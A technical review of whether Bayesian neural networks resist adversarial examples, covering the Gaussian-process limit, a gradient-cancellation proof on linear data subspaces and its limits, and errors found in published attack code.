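Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, derive the connection for networks of any depth. With one hidden layer of $N$ units, the output is

$$z(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_j\, \phi(h_j(x))$$

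where $h_j(x)$ is the weighted sum of inputs that reaches unit $j$ and $\phi$ is the activation function. The prior draws all weights independently with mean zero and gives each output weight $W_j$ the variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, so that the total variance does not grow with the width. The output is then a sum of many independent terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, it becomes Gaussian as $N$ grows. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, and that is the definition of a GP. Its mean is zero and its covariance, or kernel, is

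$$K(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(h(x))\,\phi(h(x'))\big]$$

with $\sigma_b^2$ the prior variance of the bias. The theorem needs weights of bounded variance, as *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out, so priors with very heavy tails fall outside this result.

For deeper networks, Lee and colleagues repeat the argument layer by layer. The values $h(x)$ and $h(x')$ are also Gaussian, so the expectation above depends only on their two variances and their covariance. In the first layer the covariance is $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,(x \cdot x')/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The kernel of a fully connected network of any depth therefore depends on the inputs only through the dot products $x \cdot x$, $x \cdot x'$ and $x' \cdot x'$, and the cancellation proof relies on this property.

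Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) prove in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the exact posterior over functions converges to the posterior of the GP, just as the prior converges to the GP prior. The likelihood must be a bounded, continuous function of the network's outputs on the training inputs and must not change with the width. The usual likelihoods for regression and classification meet these conditions. To check the result, they drew two million networks from the prior at each of several widths and kept each network with a probability proportional to its likelihood, which yields exact posterior samples when the dataset is tiny. As the width increased from 1 to 1,000, the mean and covariance of these samples approached those of the GP.

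Hron and colleagues warn that their main result does not by itself imply that the predictive mean converges. This also requires a condition that keeps rare networks with extreme outputs from dominating the average. Bortolussi and colleagues need the mean *gradient* to converge, which they show by assuming that the orthogonal gradient operator is bounded.

### Why the orthogonal part vanishes

For regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean of a GP is a weighted sum of kernel values, with one term for each training input $x_i$:

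$$m(x) = \sum_i a_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad a = \big(K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} y$$

Here $K_{XX}$ is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs and $y$ is the list of training targets. The coefficients $a_i$ do not depend on $x$, so the slope depends on $x$ only through the kernel.

Now suppose that the data manifold is a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, and let $v$ be a unit vector orthogonal to it. Write the kernel as $g(x \cdot x,\; x \cdot x_i,\; x_i \cdot x_i)$, and let $D_1 g$ and $D_2 g$ be the derivatives of $g$ with respect to its first and second arguments. The slope of each term in direction $v$ is

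$$\partial_v K(x, x_i) = 2\,(v \cdot x)\, D_1 g + (v \cdot x_i)\, D_2 g$$

If the attacked input $x$ lies on the subspace, $v \cdot x = 0$. Every training input lies there too, so $v \cdot x_i = 0$. Each term is therefore zero, which makes the slope of the mean zero.

In the opening example, each training input has the form $(c, 0)$, so its dot product with a test input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $c\,x_1$, which doesn't depend on $x_2$. The kernel depends on $x_2$ only through $x \cdot x = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, whose derivative with respect to $x_2$ is zero at $x_2 = 0$.

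The same reasoning applies to kernels that depend on squared distance, such as the RBF kernel, because the difference between two points in a subspace also lies in that subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues state the theorem for coordinate differences raised to any power greater than 1, but the calculation holds in general only for squares.

The calculation does not depend on the number of training points or on how well the model fits them, so the orthogonal part of the mean gradient vanishes even for a small dataset. The parallel part can be nonzero, but following it only moves the input along the subspace.

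For classification, the posterior is no longer Gaussian, but the mean of the score $z(x)$ still has the form $K(x, X)\,K_{XX}^{-1}\,\bar{z}$, where $K(x, X)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, and $\bar{z}$ contains the posterior mean scores at those inputs. Since $\bar{z}$ does not depend on $x$, the slope vanishes as before. A BNN classifier averages class probabilities rather than scores, but the slope of the GP's averaged probabilities also vanishes, because the whole distribution of $z(x)$ depends on $x$ only through kernel values, which all have zero slope across the subspace.

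### What the theorems require

The proof of 2022 gives up generality in the shape of the data and gains it in their quantity.

| | Theorem of 2020 | Theorems of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | Smooth almost everywhere | Linear subspace |
| Amount of training data | Infinite | Any |
| Width | Infinite | Infinite |
| Prior | Uniform or wide Gaussian | Independent Gaussians, scaled to the width |
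| Posterior | Exact | Exact |
| What averages to zero | Gradient of the loss | Orthogonal gradient of the output |

The 2022 theorems also require the attacked input to lie exactly on the subspace and the kernel to be twice differentiable. ReLU activations have a kink at zero, where Bortolussi and colleagues use subderivatives, a generalised kind of slope, instead of derivatives.

The subspace has to pass through the origin. If all the data lay on the line $x_2 = 1$, the dot product $x \cdot x_i$ would contain the term $x_2 \times 1$, which has slope 1 in $x_2$. The same problem arises on curved manifolds. On a circle around the origin, the direction $v$ orthogonal to the circle at $x$ is the direction of $x$, so $v \cdot x$ is as large as it can be. Bortolussi and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that the result holds approximately on curved manifolds. They reason that under many kernels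 only nearby training points affect a prediction, and a small patch of a smooth manifold is nearly flat.

They also extend the result to convolutional networks, but this extension is doubtful in general. A convolutional network's kernel may give each pixel's product $x_k x'_k$ a different weight $c_k$. The slope then contains $\sum_k c_k v_k x_{ik}$, where $x_{ik}$ is pixel $k$ of training input $i$, and this sum can be nonzero even when $v \cdot x_i = 0$.

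### The sampled networks stay steep

The orthogonal gradient is zero only on average, and Bortolussi and colleagues remark that its variance generally does not vanish. In the opening example, the slope has mean 0 and variance 25.

For a GP with data on a linear subspace, the posterior variance of the slope orthogonal to the subspace exactly equals its prior variance. Observing data reduces a quantity's variance only to the extent that the quantity covaries with the outputs at the training inputs. For the orthogonal slope, this covariance is $\partial_v K(x, x_i)$, which is zero. A network drawn from the posterior is therefore typically as steep in the orthogonal direction as one drawn from the prior.

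The same thing happens at finite width, for the reason Izmailov and colleagues gave for the black corner pixels of MNIST. Under an independent prior, weights that never affect the likelihood keep their prior distribution and stay independent of all the other weights. If every first-layer weight has the same Gaussian prior, this is also true of the first-layer weights' components along any direction orthogonal to the data.

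That fact also yields a shorter proof of cancellation, with no need for infinite width. Let $u_j$ be the component of hidden unit $j$'s incoming weights in the orthogonal direction $v$. At a point on the subspace, the network's slope in direction $v$ is

$$\partial_v f(x) = \sum_j r_j\, u_j$$

where $r_j$ measures how strongly the output responds to unit $j$. On the subspace the $u_j$ have no effect on any unit, so $r_j$ does not depend on them. The posterior of each $u_j$ is a Gaussian centred on zero, and the average slope is therefore exactly zero in a fully connected network of any width or depth. Reversing the sign of every $u_j$ produces a partner with the same outputs on the data and the opposite slope. Unlike the partners of 2020, it has exactly the same posterior density, and the reversal preserves volume. The equal weighting that was missing from the first argument does hold here,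 thanks to the symmetry of the prior and the flatness of the subspace.

In this setting, a single network can be even more robust than the BNN. Weight decay shrinks every $u_j$ to zero, so orthogonal input changes of any size have no effect on the network's output, whereas they leave the BNN's average output unchanged only to first order.

### A test on a line

The first measurements used the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. Carbone and colleagues sampled BNNs with HMC, varied the width from 32 to 512 neurons per layer and the training set from 5,000 to 15,000 points, and computed the average loss gradient at 100 test points. They kept only models with more than 80% accuracy. The average gradient shrank as the networks and training sets grew.

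Bortolussi and colleagues designed a test that fits their theorem more closely. Their inputs lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$ in the plane, and the target is $2x_1^2/10 - x_1$. They trained networks with one hidden layer, using HMC or ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and measured the slope at 70 points on the line. The HMC runs used three values of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise assumed in the likelihood. The table gives the average size of the orthogonal gradient.

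| Method | 16 neurons | 64 neurons | 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, σ = 0.4 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.013 |
| HMC, σ = 0.25 | 0.098 | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| HMC, σ = 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Ordinary training | 0.434 | 0.261 | 0.123 |

The orthogonal gradient fell as the networks grew wider, except for a small rise from 16 to 64 neurons at σ = 0.4. At 512 neurons, the orthogonal gradient of the ordinary network was between 2.6 and 9 times that of the BNNs. The parallel gradient hardly changed with width, staying at about 1.2 to 1.3 for HMC and a little over 1.5 for ordinary training, so the BNNs had not simply become flat everywhere.

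Bortolussi and colleagues interpret the fall as convergence towards the infinite limit. But on a line through the origin, the exact average is zero at every width, provided that the prior on the first-layer weights is the symmetric Gaussian their theory uses. The values in the HMC rows are then sampling error, from too few samples or from chains that had not fully explored the posterior. They support the cancellation but are poor evidence about the effect of width. The ordinary network's gradient also fell by a factor of 3.5 from 16 to 512 neurons, more than in two of the three HMC rows. Averaging over a posterior cannot explain that fall, because the gradient came from a single network.

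Why ordinary training leaves a slope at all is well understood. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study gradient descent on data confined to a subspace. Each update to a first-layer weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so it never touches the components orthogonal to the data. Those components keep their random starting values. Suppose that $k$ of the network's $m$ hidden units are active at a data point and that $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions are orthogonal to the data. The orthogonal gradient then has length at least

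$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$. If half the units are active and half the dimensions are orthogonal, this is about 0.35. The guarantee is strong for images, which have hundreds of nearly unused directions, but for a line in the plane $\ell = 1$ and the probability is only 6%. The mechanism is the same in both cases.

Melamed and colleagues find that starting from smaller weights or penalizing large ones makes the network more robust in these directions. Bortolussi and colleagues mention no such penalty for the ordinary networks in their test, so part of the BNNs' advantage may have come from the choice of baseline.

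### Gradients on images

Nobody knows the data manifold of real images exactly, so neither paper could isolate the part of the gradient orthogonal to it. Both instead report how the whole loss gradient changed as it was averaged over more posterior samples. The HMC network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and reached about 95% accuracy on MNIST and 89% on FashionMNIST. The VI network had three hidden layers and reached 95% and 92%.

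Carbone and colleagues computed the averaged gradient for 1,000 test images from each dataset. With a single sampled network, the gradient was clearly different from zero. Its components shrank as more samples were added and settled around zero by about 100 samples. Bortolussi and colleagues repeated the test on 250 images per dataset, measuring the gradient's length, and found that it also fell steadily. In both papers the gradient dropped faster with HMC than with VI, and in the later one it also reached a lower value. They attribute the difference to VI's cruder approximation of the posterior.

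Some of this fall would occur in any case. The average of $M$ independent random slopes with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ is typically about $s/\sqrt{M}$ in size. If an attacker drew 100 networks at random from the two in the opening example, the average slope would usually be around 0.5, and with 10,000 networks it would be around 0.05. If the true mean were not zero, the average would still shrink at first and then level off at the true mean. The level the gradient finally reaches is therefore better evidence of cancellation than the fall itself. The theory predicts a gradient close to zero, but such a gradient may still be useful to an attacker, since FGSM uses only the sign of each component. Both papers therefore also measured accuracy under attack.

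The theorems concern the exact posterior, but the HMC runs on MNIST were short. They collected 500 samples with 10 simulation steps each, or 5,000 steps in total. The reference run on CIFAR-10, which used a different and deeper network, took 70,248 steps for every sample. The MNIST chain probably explored only a small part of the posterior, so the measured gradients may differ from those of the exact average.

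## What the cancellation proof leaves open

Bortolussi and colleagues prove that the average output of an infinitely wide BNN has zero slope in every direction orthogonal to a flat data manifold. The slope at a data point only describes the effect of very small changes, but an attacker takes steps of a fixed size. The attacker may also move along the manifold, which the proof doesn't cover. The proof assumes the manifold is flat, and real data manifolds are probably curved.

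### Finite steps off a flat subspace

For a GP with an RBF kernel, the effect of a whole step has an exact formula. Suppose that the attacked input $x$ and all training inputs $x_i$ lie on a linear subspace, and let $v$ be a step of any length orthogonal to it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\|x + v - x_i\|^2 = \|x - x_i\|^2 + \|v\|^2$$

Every kernel value $\exp(-\|x + v - x_i\|^2/2l^2)$ therefore shrinks by the same factor, and so does the posterior mean:

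$$m(x + v) = \sum_i a_i\, K(x + v, x_i) = e^{-\|v\|^2/2l^2}\, m(x)$$

If the sign of $m$ decides the class, an orthogonal step can't change the predicted class, whatever its length and however the attacker finds it. This is much stronger than a vanishing gradient. A step of length $l$ multiplies the mean by 0.61. If the prior variance is 1 and the posterior variance starts at 0.05, the step also raises the posterior variance to 0.65, so the GP becomes less certain but still predicts the same class.

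Infinitely wide ReLU networks have a different kernel, which gives no such guarantee. With one hidden layer and no biases, it is proportional to

$$K(x, x') = \sqrt{\|x\|^2\|x'\|^2 - (x \cdot x')^2} + (\pi - \theta)\; x \cdot x'$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. An orthogonal step leaves $x \cdot x_i$ unchanged but makes $x$ longer, which affects different kernel values by different factors. Take two noise-free training inputs on the horizontal axis, $(1, 0)$ with label 1 and $(-2, 0)$ with label −1. The posterior mean at the point $(-1, t)$, for $t \ge 0$, is

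$$m(-1, t) = -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{t - \arctan t}{2\pi}$$

At $t = 0$ both the slope and the curvature are zero, but the mean turns positive at $t \approx 4.5$. The attacker would do better to move along the axis, where a step of length 1 changes the prediction. The off-axis weakness is mild in this example, but the zero gradient did not rule it out.

### Curved data bring the gradient back

Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, derived the gradient of the RBF posterior mean in order to attack GP classifiers. In a unit direction $v$, the slope is

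$$\partial_v m(x) = \frac{1}{l^2} \sum_i a_i\, K(x, x_i)\; (x_i - x) \cdot v$$

On a flat subspace every factor $(x_i - x) \cdot v$ is zero. On a circle or sphere of radius $R$, with $v$ pointing outwards at $x$, it is

$$(x_i - x) \cdot v = -\frac{\|x_i - x\|^2}{2R}$$

This is nonzero for every training input other than $x$ itself, and the sum generally does not cancel.

The formula also shows roughly how near the influential training points must be for the approximate cancellation that Bortolussi and colleagues expect on curved manifolds. A training point at distance $l$ contributes a factor of size $l^2/2R$ in the outward direction, compared with up to about $l$ along the surface. The outward slope is therefore small relative to the slope along the surface only if the kernel's length scale is much smaller than the radius of curvature $R$.

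The kernel of a fully connected network depends on the inputs only through their dot products, so the gradient of the posterior mean is always a weighted sum of $x$ and the training inputs. The exact theorem therefore covers only directions orthogonal to the *linear span* of the data, the smallest flat subspace through the origin that contains the data. A circle around the origin is one-dimensional but spans the whole plane, so the theorem covers no direction in that plane. The 60,000 training images of MNIST span nearly every direction in which their pixels vary, so the theorem covers little more than changes to pixels that are black in every image.

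### Attacks along the data

Even on a flat subspace, the attacker can combine an orthogonal step $v$ with a step $u$ along the subspace. For the RBF kernel, this gives $m(x + u + v) = e^{-\|v\|^2/2l^2}\, m(x + u)$, so only $u$ can change the class, and the theorem does not bound the effect of $u$.

Bortolussi and colleagues argue that the parallel gradient points only towards places on the manifold where the loss is higher. If the model were correct everywhere on the manifold, an attacker following this gradient could change the model's answer only by changing the true class. But a model trained on finite data makes some errors there, and rare errors may be enough for an attack to succeed, as Bekasov and Murray found on the concentric spheres.

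High dimension makes such errors easier to reach. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) cites several proofs that, if a classifier on an $n$-dimensional input space makes at least some errors, an attacker can change the label of a correctly classified input with a perturbation of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the input's norm. These results depend on how the data are distributed. Something similar may hold within a data manifold that itself has many dimensions.

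### From the slope of an output to the slope of a loss

The 2022 theorems concern the gradient of the network's output, whereas attacks use the gradient of a loss. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, derive the relation between the two for a two-class network with a single score $f$, label $y = \pm 1$ and cross-entropy loss. The loss gradient is $\nabla f$ multiplied by a number that is never zero, so one gradient vanishes exactly when the other does. In this setting, FGSM moves each pixel by $-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f)$.

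Bortolussi and colleagues use the same chain rule, but in a BNN each sampled network multiplies its gradient by a different number. Suppose the true label is 1 and the posterior contains two equally probable networks.

| | Score | Slope of score | Slope of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 3 | 5 | −0.24 |
| Network B | 0 | −5 | 2.50 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0 | 1.13 |

The average loss has a nonzero slope even though the average score is flat. The attack hardly changes network A's loss because its prediction is already confident, but it changes network B's loss a lot because its prediction is uncertain. Averaging the class probabilities before computing the loss also gives a nonzero slope, about 0.71.

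The average loss gradient also vanishes if a network's slope is independent of its score. This is true on a linear subspace for GPs with the kernels in the theorem. The slope orthogonal to the subspace has zero covariance with every output on it, and because these variables are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. They remain independent after training because the data provide information only about outputs on the subspace. The step from output gradient to loss gradient is therefore sound in the theorem's setting, but it may fail on curved data, where the slope and the score can be correlated.

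### The same mean without a posterior

Kernel ridge regression is a standard method with no probabilities in it. It looks for the function $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \|f\|_K^2$$

where the norm $\|f\|_K$ is large for functions that are complex by the standards of the kernel. With $\lambda$ equal to the noise variance $\sigma^2$, the solution is exactly the posterior mean of GP regression. The ridge predictor is a single deterministic function, so it has no sampled networks whose gradients could cancel. Yet its orthogonal slope on a linear subspace is zero, and with an RBF kernel it has the same protection against orthogonal steps of any length.

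In regression, then, the kernel and the penalty make the posterior mean robust. Averaging is necessary only when starting from individual posterior samples, which are steep. The posterior also provides a variance, which can be used to detect when an input has left the subspace.

Bortolussi and colleagues also found, in their test on a line, that a GP that assumed noisier data had smaller orthogonal slopes at points away from the line. They took this as a sign that uncertainty improves robustness. But the assumed noise variance $\sigma^2$ enters the mean only as the ridge penalty, so kernel ridge regression with a larger $\lambda$ would give the same smaller slopes.

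Averages over ordinary networks can also have the property. In the infinite-width limit, with suitable initialisation and small learning rates, a network trained by gradient descent on squared error also becomes a kernel method. Its kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how similarly the network's outputs at two inputs respond to small weight changes. Tsilivis and Kempe give the trained network's average output over random initialisations, which has the ridge form with $\lambda = 0$. For fully connected networks, the NTK depends on the same dot products as the GP kernel, so on a linear subspace this average is equally flat, except where the kernel has a kink.

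Carbone and colleagues doubted that the posterior is the only ensemble with this property. They also reported that FGSM and PGD worked against deep ensembles, and concluded that averaging alone is not enough. However, the slope left in an average of $M$ networks typically falls only as $1/\sqrt{M}$, so a small ensemble would stay vulnerable even if the average over infinitely many networks were flat.

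### Attacks on the infinite limit

If curvature and attacks along the data matter in practice, GPs and infinitely wide networks should have adversarial examples on real images, and they do. The 2018 attack by Grosse and colleagues always fooled a GP classifier, but it set no limit on the size of the change, so the success rate alone is weak evidence about robustness. The average change per feature was 0.03 for telling a 3 from an 8 and 0.053 for a 1 from a 9, but 0.194 for trousers from ankle boots. The GP was infinitely wide, but with only 750 training examples it was far from the limit of infinite data.

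Tsilivis and Kempe attacked wide networks using only the NTK and the labelled training data. They trained two-layer networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units on MNIST and on a CIFAR-10 task of telling cars from planes. Once they subtracted each network's output before training, the gradients computed from the kernel closely matched those of the networks throughout training. The attack eventually drove accuracy to 0% at the usual radii of 0.3 and 8/255, without using the trained weights.

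This NTK is not the kernel of a BNN, but it too depends only on dot products. The kernel gradients were therefore linear combinations of the attacked image and the training images. An attacker can break such a model with a perturbation that lies within the span of those images.

Tsilivis and Kempe also split the kernel predictor into features, one for each eigenvector of the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Features with large eigenvalues tended to survive attack. Many others predicted the label well but were not robust. In GP regression, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ multiplies the contribution of a feature with eigenvalue $\mu$ by $\mu/(\mu + \sigma^2)$, so it suppresses the features with small eigenvalues most. This might make the model more robust, but probably not by much. When Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the most robust features, they gained some robustness on cars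 and planes, but on ten-class MNIST they could not reach useful accuracy without losing robustness.

De Palma and colleagues prove that in an infinitely wide network with random weights, the distance from a given input to the nearest decision boundary is, with high probability, at least of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the input's norm, ignoring logarithmic factors. Moving the input a fixed fraction of its norm in any one direction chosen in advance usually leaves its class unchanged, so random noise is much less likely to change the class than a perturbation of the same size in the worst direction.

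The guarantee also extends to a single function drawn from a BNN's posterior, assuming the true labelling was itself drawn from the prior. This holds because a posterior draw, averaged over the labels that the prior could produce, has the same distribution as a prior draw. The argument doesn't cover the posterior mean. The guarantee is also weak in high dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $n = 3{,}072$ input values, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.018, which is below the usual radius of 0.031. This comparison is only rough because the constants in the theorem are not sharp.

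There is also evidence in favour of GPs. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) reports a GP classifier that was accurate and provably robust against attackers who can change only a few input values.

### Finite networks and approximate posteriors

Carbone and colleagues concede that BNNs never reach the limit in their theorem in practice, and are more worried that no rigorous test measures how close a given BNN is to it. GPs are a limited substitute because, as Feng and colleagues point out, classifying images with GPs requires approximations that may not match the exact posterior.

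When the data lie on a linear subspace, the symmetry of the Gaussian prior makes the exact posterior's average slope zero in directions the data don't use. This holds at any width, so width is not the main obstacle. The approximate posterior, however, may break the symmetry. Mean-field VI preserves it for a pixel that is black in every training image, because the best fit leaves that pixel's weights at the prior. But when an unused direction combines several pixels whose weights have different fitted variances, the weight components along the subspace and perpendicular to it become correlated, and the slopes need not cancel.

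Monte Carlo dropout has a more basic problem, because all its samples share one set of learned weights. If training leaves an orthogonal component in a first-layer weight vector, no dropout sample contains the opposite component.

A finite number of samples matters too, especially if the defender stores a fixed set of $M$ networks, as one might with HMC. Suppose that $k$ pixels are black in all training images and that each network has independent random slopes of typical size $s$ in them. The average of the stored networks then has slopes of about $s/\sqrt{M}$. An attacker who knows these networks can move all $k$ pixels by $\varepsilon$ and shift the output by roughly

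$$0.8\,\frac{\varepsilon k s}{\sqrt{M}}$$

With 100 networks, the shift is a tenth as large as with one. But if the number of unused pixels doubles and $s$ stays the same, the defender needs four times as many networks for the same protection. Drawing new networks for every prediction would prevent the attacker from exploiting this particular error.

Bortolussi and colleagues expect less computationally intensive approximations to offer protection that depends on their quality, and they cite their experiments as support. Feng and colleagues disagree, having found errors in the attacks used in those experiments. They accept the theory for the infinite limit but conclude that it does not seem to explain how finite BNNs behave.

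### Adversarial examples at a point with zero gradient

A gradient attack that starts at a point with zero gradient has no direction to follow. But many versions of PGD start from a random point within the radius, and that point usually lies off the data manifold. In the test on a line, the GP's orthogonal slope was zero on the line but not away from it. So even for gradient-based attacks, the theorem covers only gradients the attacker computes on the subspace.

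Bortolussi and colleagues state that their proof gives no guarantee against attacks that do not use gradients. They therefore also tested ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from differences between the model's outputs, and report that it too was less effective against BNNs than against ordinary networks. This is weak evidence that adversarial examples are rare, because ZOO estimates the same gradient. On a linear subspace, the exact posterior average has the same value at $x + v$ and $x - v$, so the difference between these outputs is zero for any length of $v$, even if both points are adversarial.

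An attacker can also do without the target's gradient by finding adversarial examples on another model. Grosse and colleagues fooled BNNs this way, using images made for their GP.

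## How to attack a prediction averaged over many networks

A BNN can appear robust merely because the attack followed a bad gradient. Bad gradients are easy to produce because the attacker has to differentiate an average over networks, and most attack software assumes a single network. Feng and colleagues checked the public code behind four papers that reported robust BNNs or successful detection of attacks, and found errors in the code for all four.

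### The loss of the average and the average loss

Let $p_m$ be the probability that posterior sample $m$ assigns to the true class, and let $\ell_m = -\log p_m$ be that sample's cross-entropy loss. The BNN predicts with the average $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$, so the attacker should raise $-\log \bar p$, the loss of the average. Since $\nabla p_m = -p_m \nabla \ell_m$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x(-\log \bar p) = -\frac{\sum_m \nabla_x p_m}{\sum_j p_j} = \sum_m \frac{p_m}{\sum_j p_j}\, \nabla_x \ell_m$$

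Code that computes the loss of each network separately and then averages the gradients is raising the average loss instead:

$$\nabla_x\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ell_m\Big) = \sum_m \frac{1}{M}\, \nabla_x \ell_m$$

The correct gradient weights each network by the probability it still gives the true class, while the other gradient weights all networks equally. If the attack has fooled only one of two networks, the correct gradient usually gives more weight to the one it hasn't fooled.

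| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Weight in the loss of the average | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| Weight in the average loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Network B gets half the weight in the average loss, even though lowering its probability further barely changes $\bar p$. Lowering B's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the average loss by 2.30 but reduces $\bar p$ only from 0.455 to 0.450. Lowering A's probability from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the average loss by only 0.55 but reduces $\bar p$ to 0.155. An attacker who maximises the average loss would therefore prefer the change to B, despite its much smaller effect on $\bar p$.

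Equal weights are only part of the problem, because the loss gradient also tends to be larger for networks that give the true class a low probability. In a two-class network, $\nabla \ell_m$ equals the slope of the network's score multiplied by $-(1-p_m)$, which has size 0.1 for A and 0.99 for B. If the two scores are equally steep, B supplies 91% of the gradient of the average loss, while A supplies 90% of the gradient of the loss of the average. The two gradients agree when all the networks give the true class the same probability, so the error matters most when posterior samples disagree.

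*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) made averaging the standard way to attack randomised models. It found that seven of nine defences from one conference relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partially. Its method for random networks, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimises the model's expected output. The gradient of an average output is the average of the output gradients, so an attacker can estimate it by sampling networks. But the attacker has to average the outputs before taking the logarithm in the loss, and some later work uses the name EOT for averaging the loss gradients instead.

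The number of networks sampled at each step also matters. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) write the correct gradient as a ratio of two expectations, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla p_m]/\mathbb{E}[p_m]$, and point out that estimating both from a finite sample gives a biased estimate of the ratio. With a single sample, the ratio is $\nabla p_m / p_m = -\nabla \ell_m$, whose expected value is minus the gradient of the average loss. An attack that draws one network per step therefore follows the wrong objective on average, however many steps it takes.

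Arce and colleagues remove the bias with a multilevel estimator. It picks a sample size at random, computes the ratio from the full sample, subtracts the average of the ratios computed from each half, and divides the difference by the probability of picking that size. The corrections for successive sizes add up to the exact gradient. Feng and colleagues used the plain ratio with 10 samples per step and saw no need for more, so the bias probably matters little unless the sample is tiny.

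### Applying softmax twice

An ordinary classifier outputs a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Attack libraries are written to take logits as input and apply softmax when computing the loss. A BNN must average probabilities, so its code usually outputs probabilities instead of logits. The library then applies softmax a second time. Feng and colleagues found this error in every implementation they examined.

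If a ten-class BNN is certain of the true class, the second softmax turns its probability of 1 into $e/(e+9) = 0.232$. If it is certain of a wrong class, the true class gets 0.085 instead of 0. The loss can therefore only range from 1.46 to 2.46. Written out, it is

$$-\bar p_y + \log \sum_k e^{\bar p_k}$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the averaged probability of class $k$ and $y$ is the true class. The last term always lies between 2.40 and 2.46, so the loss is roughly $2.43 - \bar p_y$ and its gradient is close to $-\nabla \bar p_y$. The correct gradient is $-\nabla \bar p_y / \bar p_y$. When $\bar p_y$ has fallen to 0.01, the correct gradient is about 100 times larger.

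Feng and colleagues say that applying softmax twice weakens the attack. It would weaken an attack that uses the size of the gradient, but FGSM and PGD use only the signs. With two classes, the loss with two softmaxes still rises whenever $\bar p_y$ falls, so every sign stays the same, but with more classes some signs can change. In code that averages loss gradients, a second softmax may help the attack, because averaging losses that are nearly linear in $p_m$ gives roughly the loss of the average. The error is still worth fixing, either by removing softmax from the loss or by passing the loss $\log \bar p_k$, which softmax turns back into $\bar p_k$.

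### Gradients that round to zero

Very confident networks cause a more serious failure. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain it with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss of a single network:

$$\nabla_x \ell = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

If the network gives the true class a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms are tiny. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the true logit leads the others by about 17, and the first term disappears. The remaining terms shrink towards zero as the lead grows. Once they also round to zero, the sign of the gradient is zero, so FGSM returns the original image and the evaluation counts it as a failed attack.

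Multiplying all of a network's logits by a constant changes none of its decisions, but a large enough constant makes the network look robust. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence with 100 steps of PGD. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient.

Feng and colleagues found the same rounding problem in the BNNs of Carbone and colleagues and Bortolussi and colleagues, along with averaged loss gradients and a double softmax. Since the last two errors partly offset each other, the rounding probably weakened the attacks most. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 to compute the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original BNN. This test is essential for a BNN because rescaling makes each network's probabilities less extreme, which can change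 the class with the highest average probability even though no single network changes its decision.

Another solution is to compute the loss directly from the logits. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the highest wrong logit minus the true logit, so it keeps a useful gradient when the probabilities saturate. Croce and Hein divide this difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which makes the loss independent of the scale of the logits.

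### One network, the wrong mode and a giant step

Zhang and colleagues proposed a regularised BNN in 2021, and the attack in their code computed its gradient on one randomly chosen network. Such a gradient can be useless for attacking the average. In the earlier example of $x_1 + 5x_2$ and $x_1 - 5x_2$, an attacker who draws the first network will change $x_2$, which has no effect on the average.

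The same code set the PGD step to 10,000 according to the text of *Attacking Bayes*, or 100,000 according to the code printed there. Both values have the same effect, because clipping after any step larger than $2\varepsilon$ puts each pixel's perturbation at $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. PGD then jumps between corners of the allowed region and never searches the inside. The gradient at each corner is correct, but the step is so large that the attack overshoots. Feng and colleagues replaced the step with $\varepsilon/10$.

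Smith and Gal's detection experiment had a fault in batch normalisation, a layer type that rescales internal values by their mean and variance. During training, these statistics come from the current batch of images; afterwards, the network should use fixed, stored values. Their code switched the whole model to training mode. This kept dropout on, as Monte Carlo dropout requires, but also made batch normalisation use the current batch's statistics, so each image's output and gradient depended on the other images in the batch. Because the code evaluated clean, attacked and noisy images separately, the batch statistics could also help distinguish the groups.

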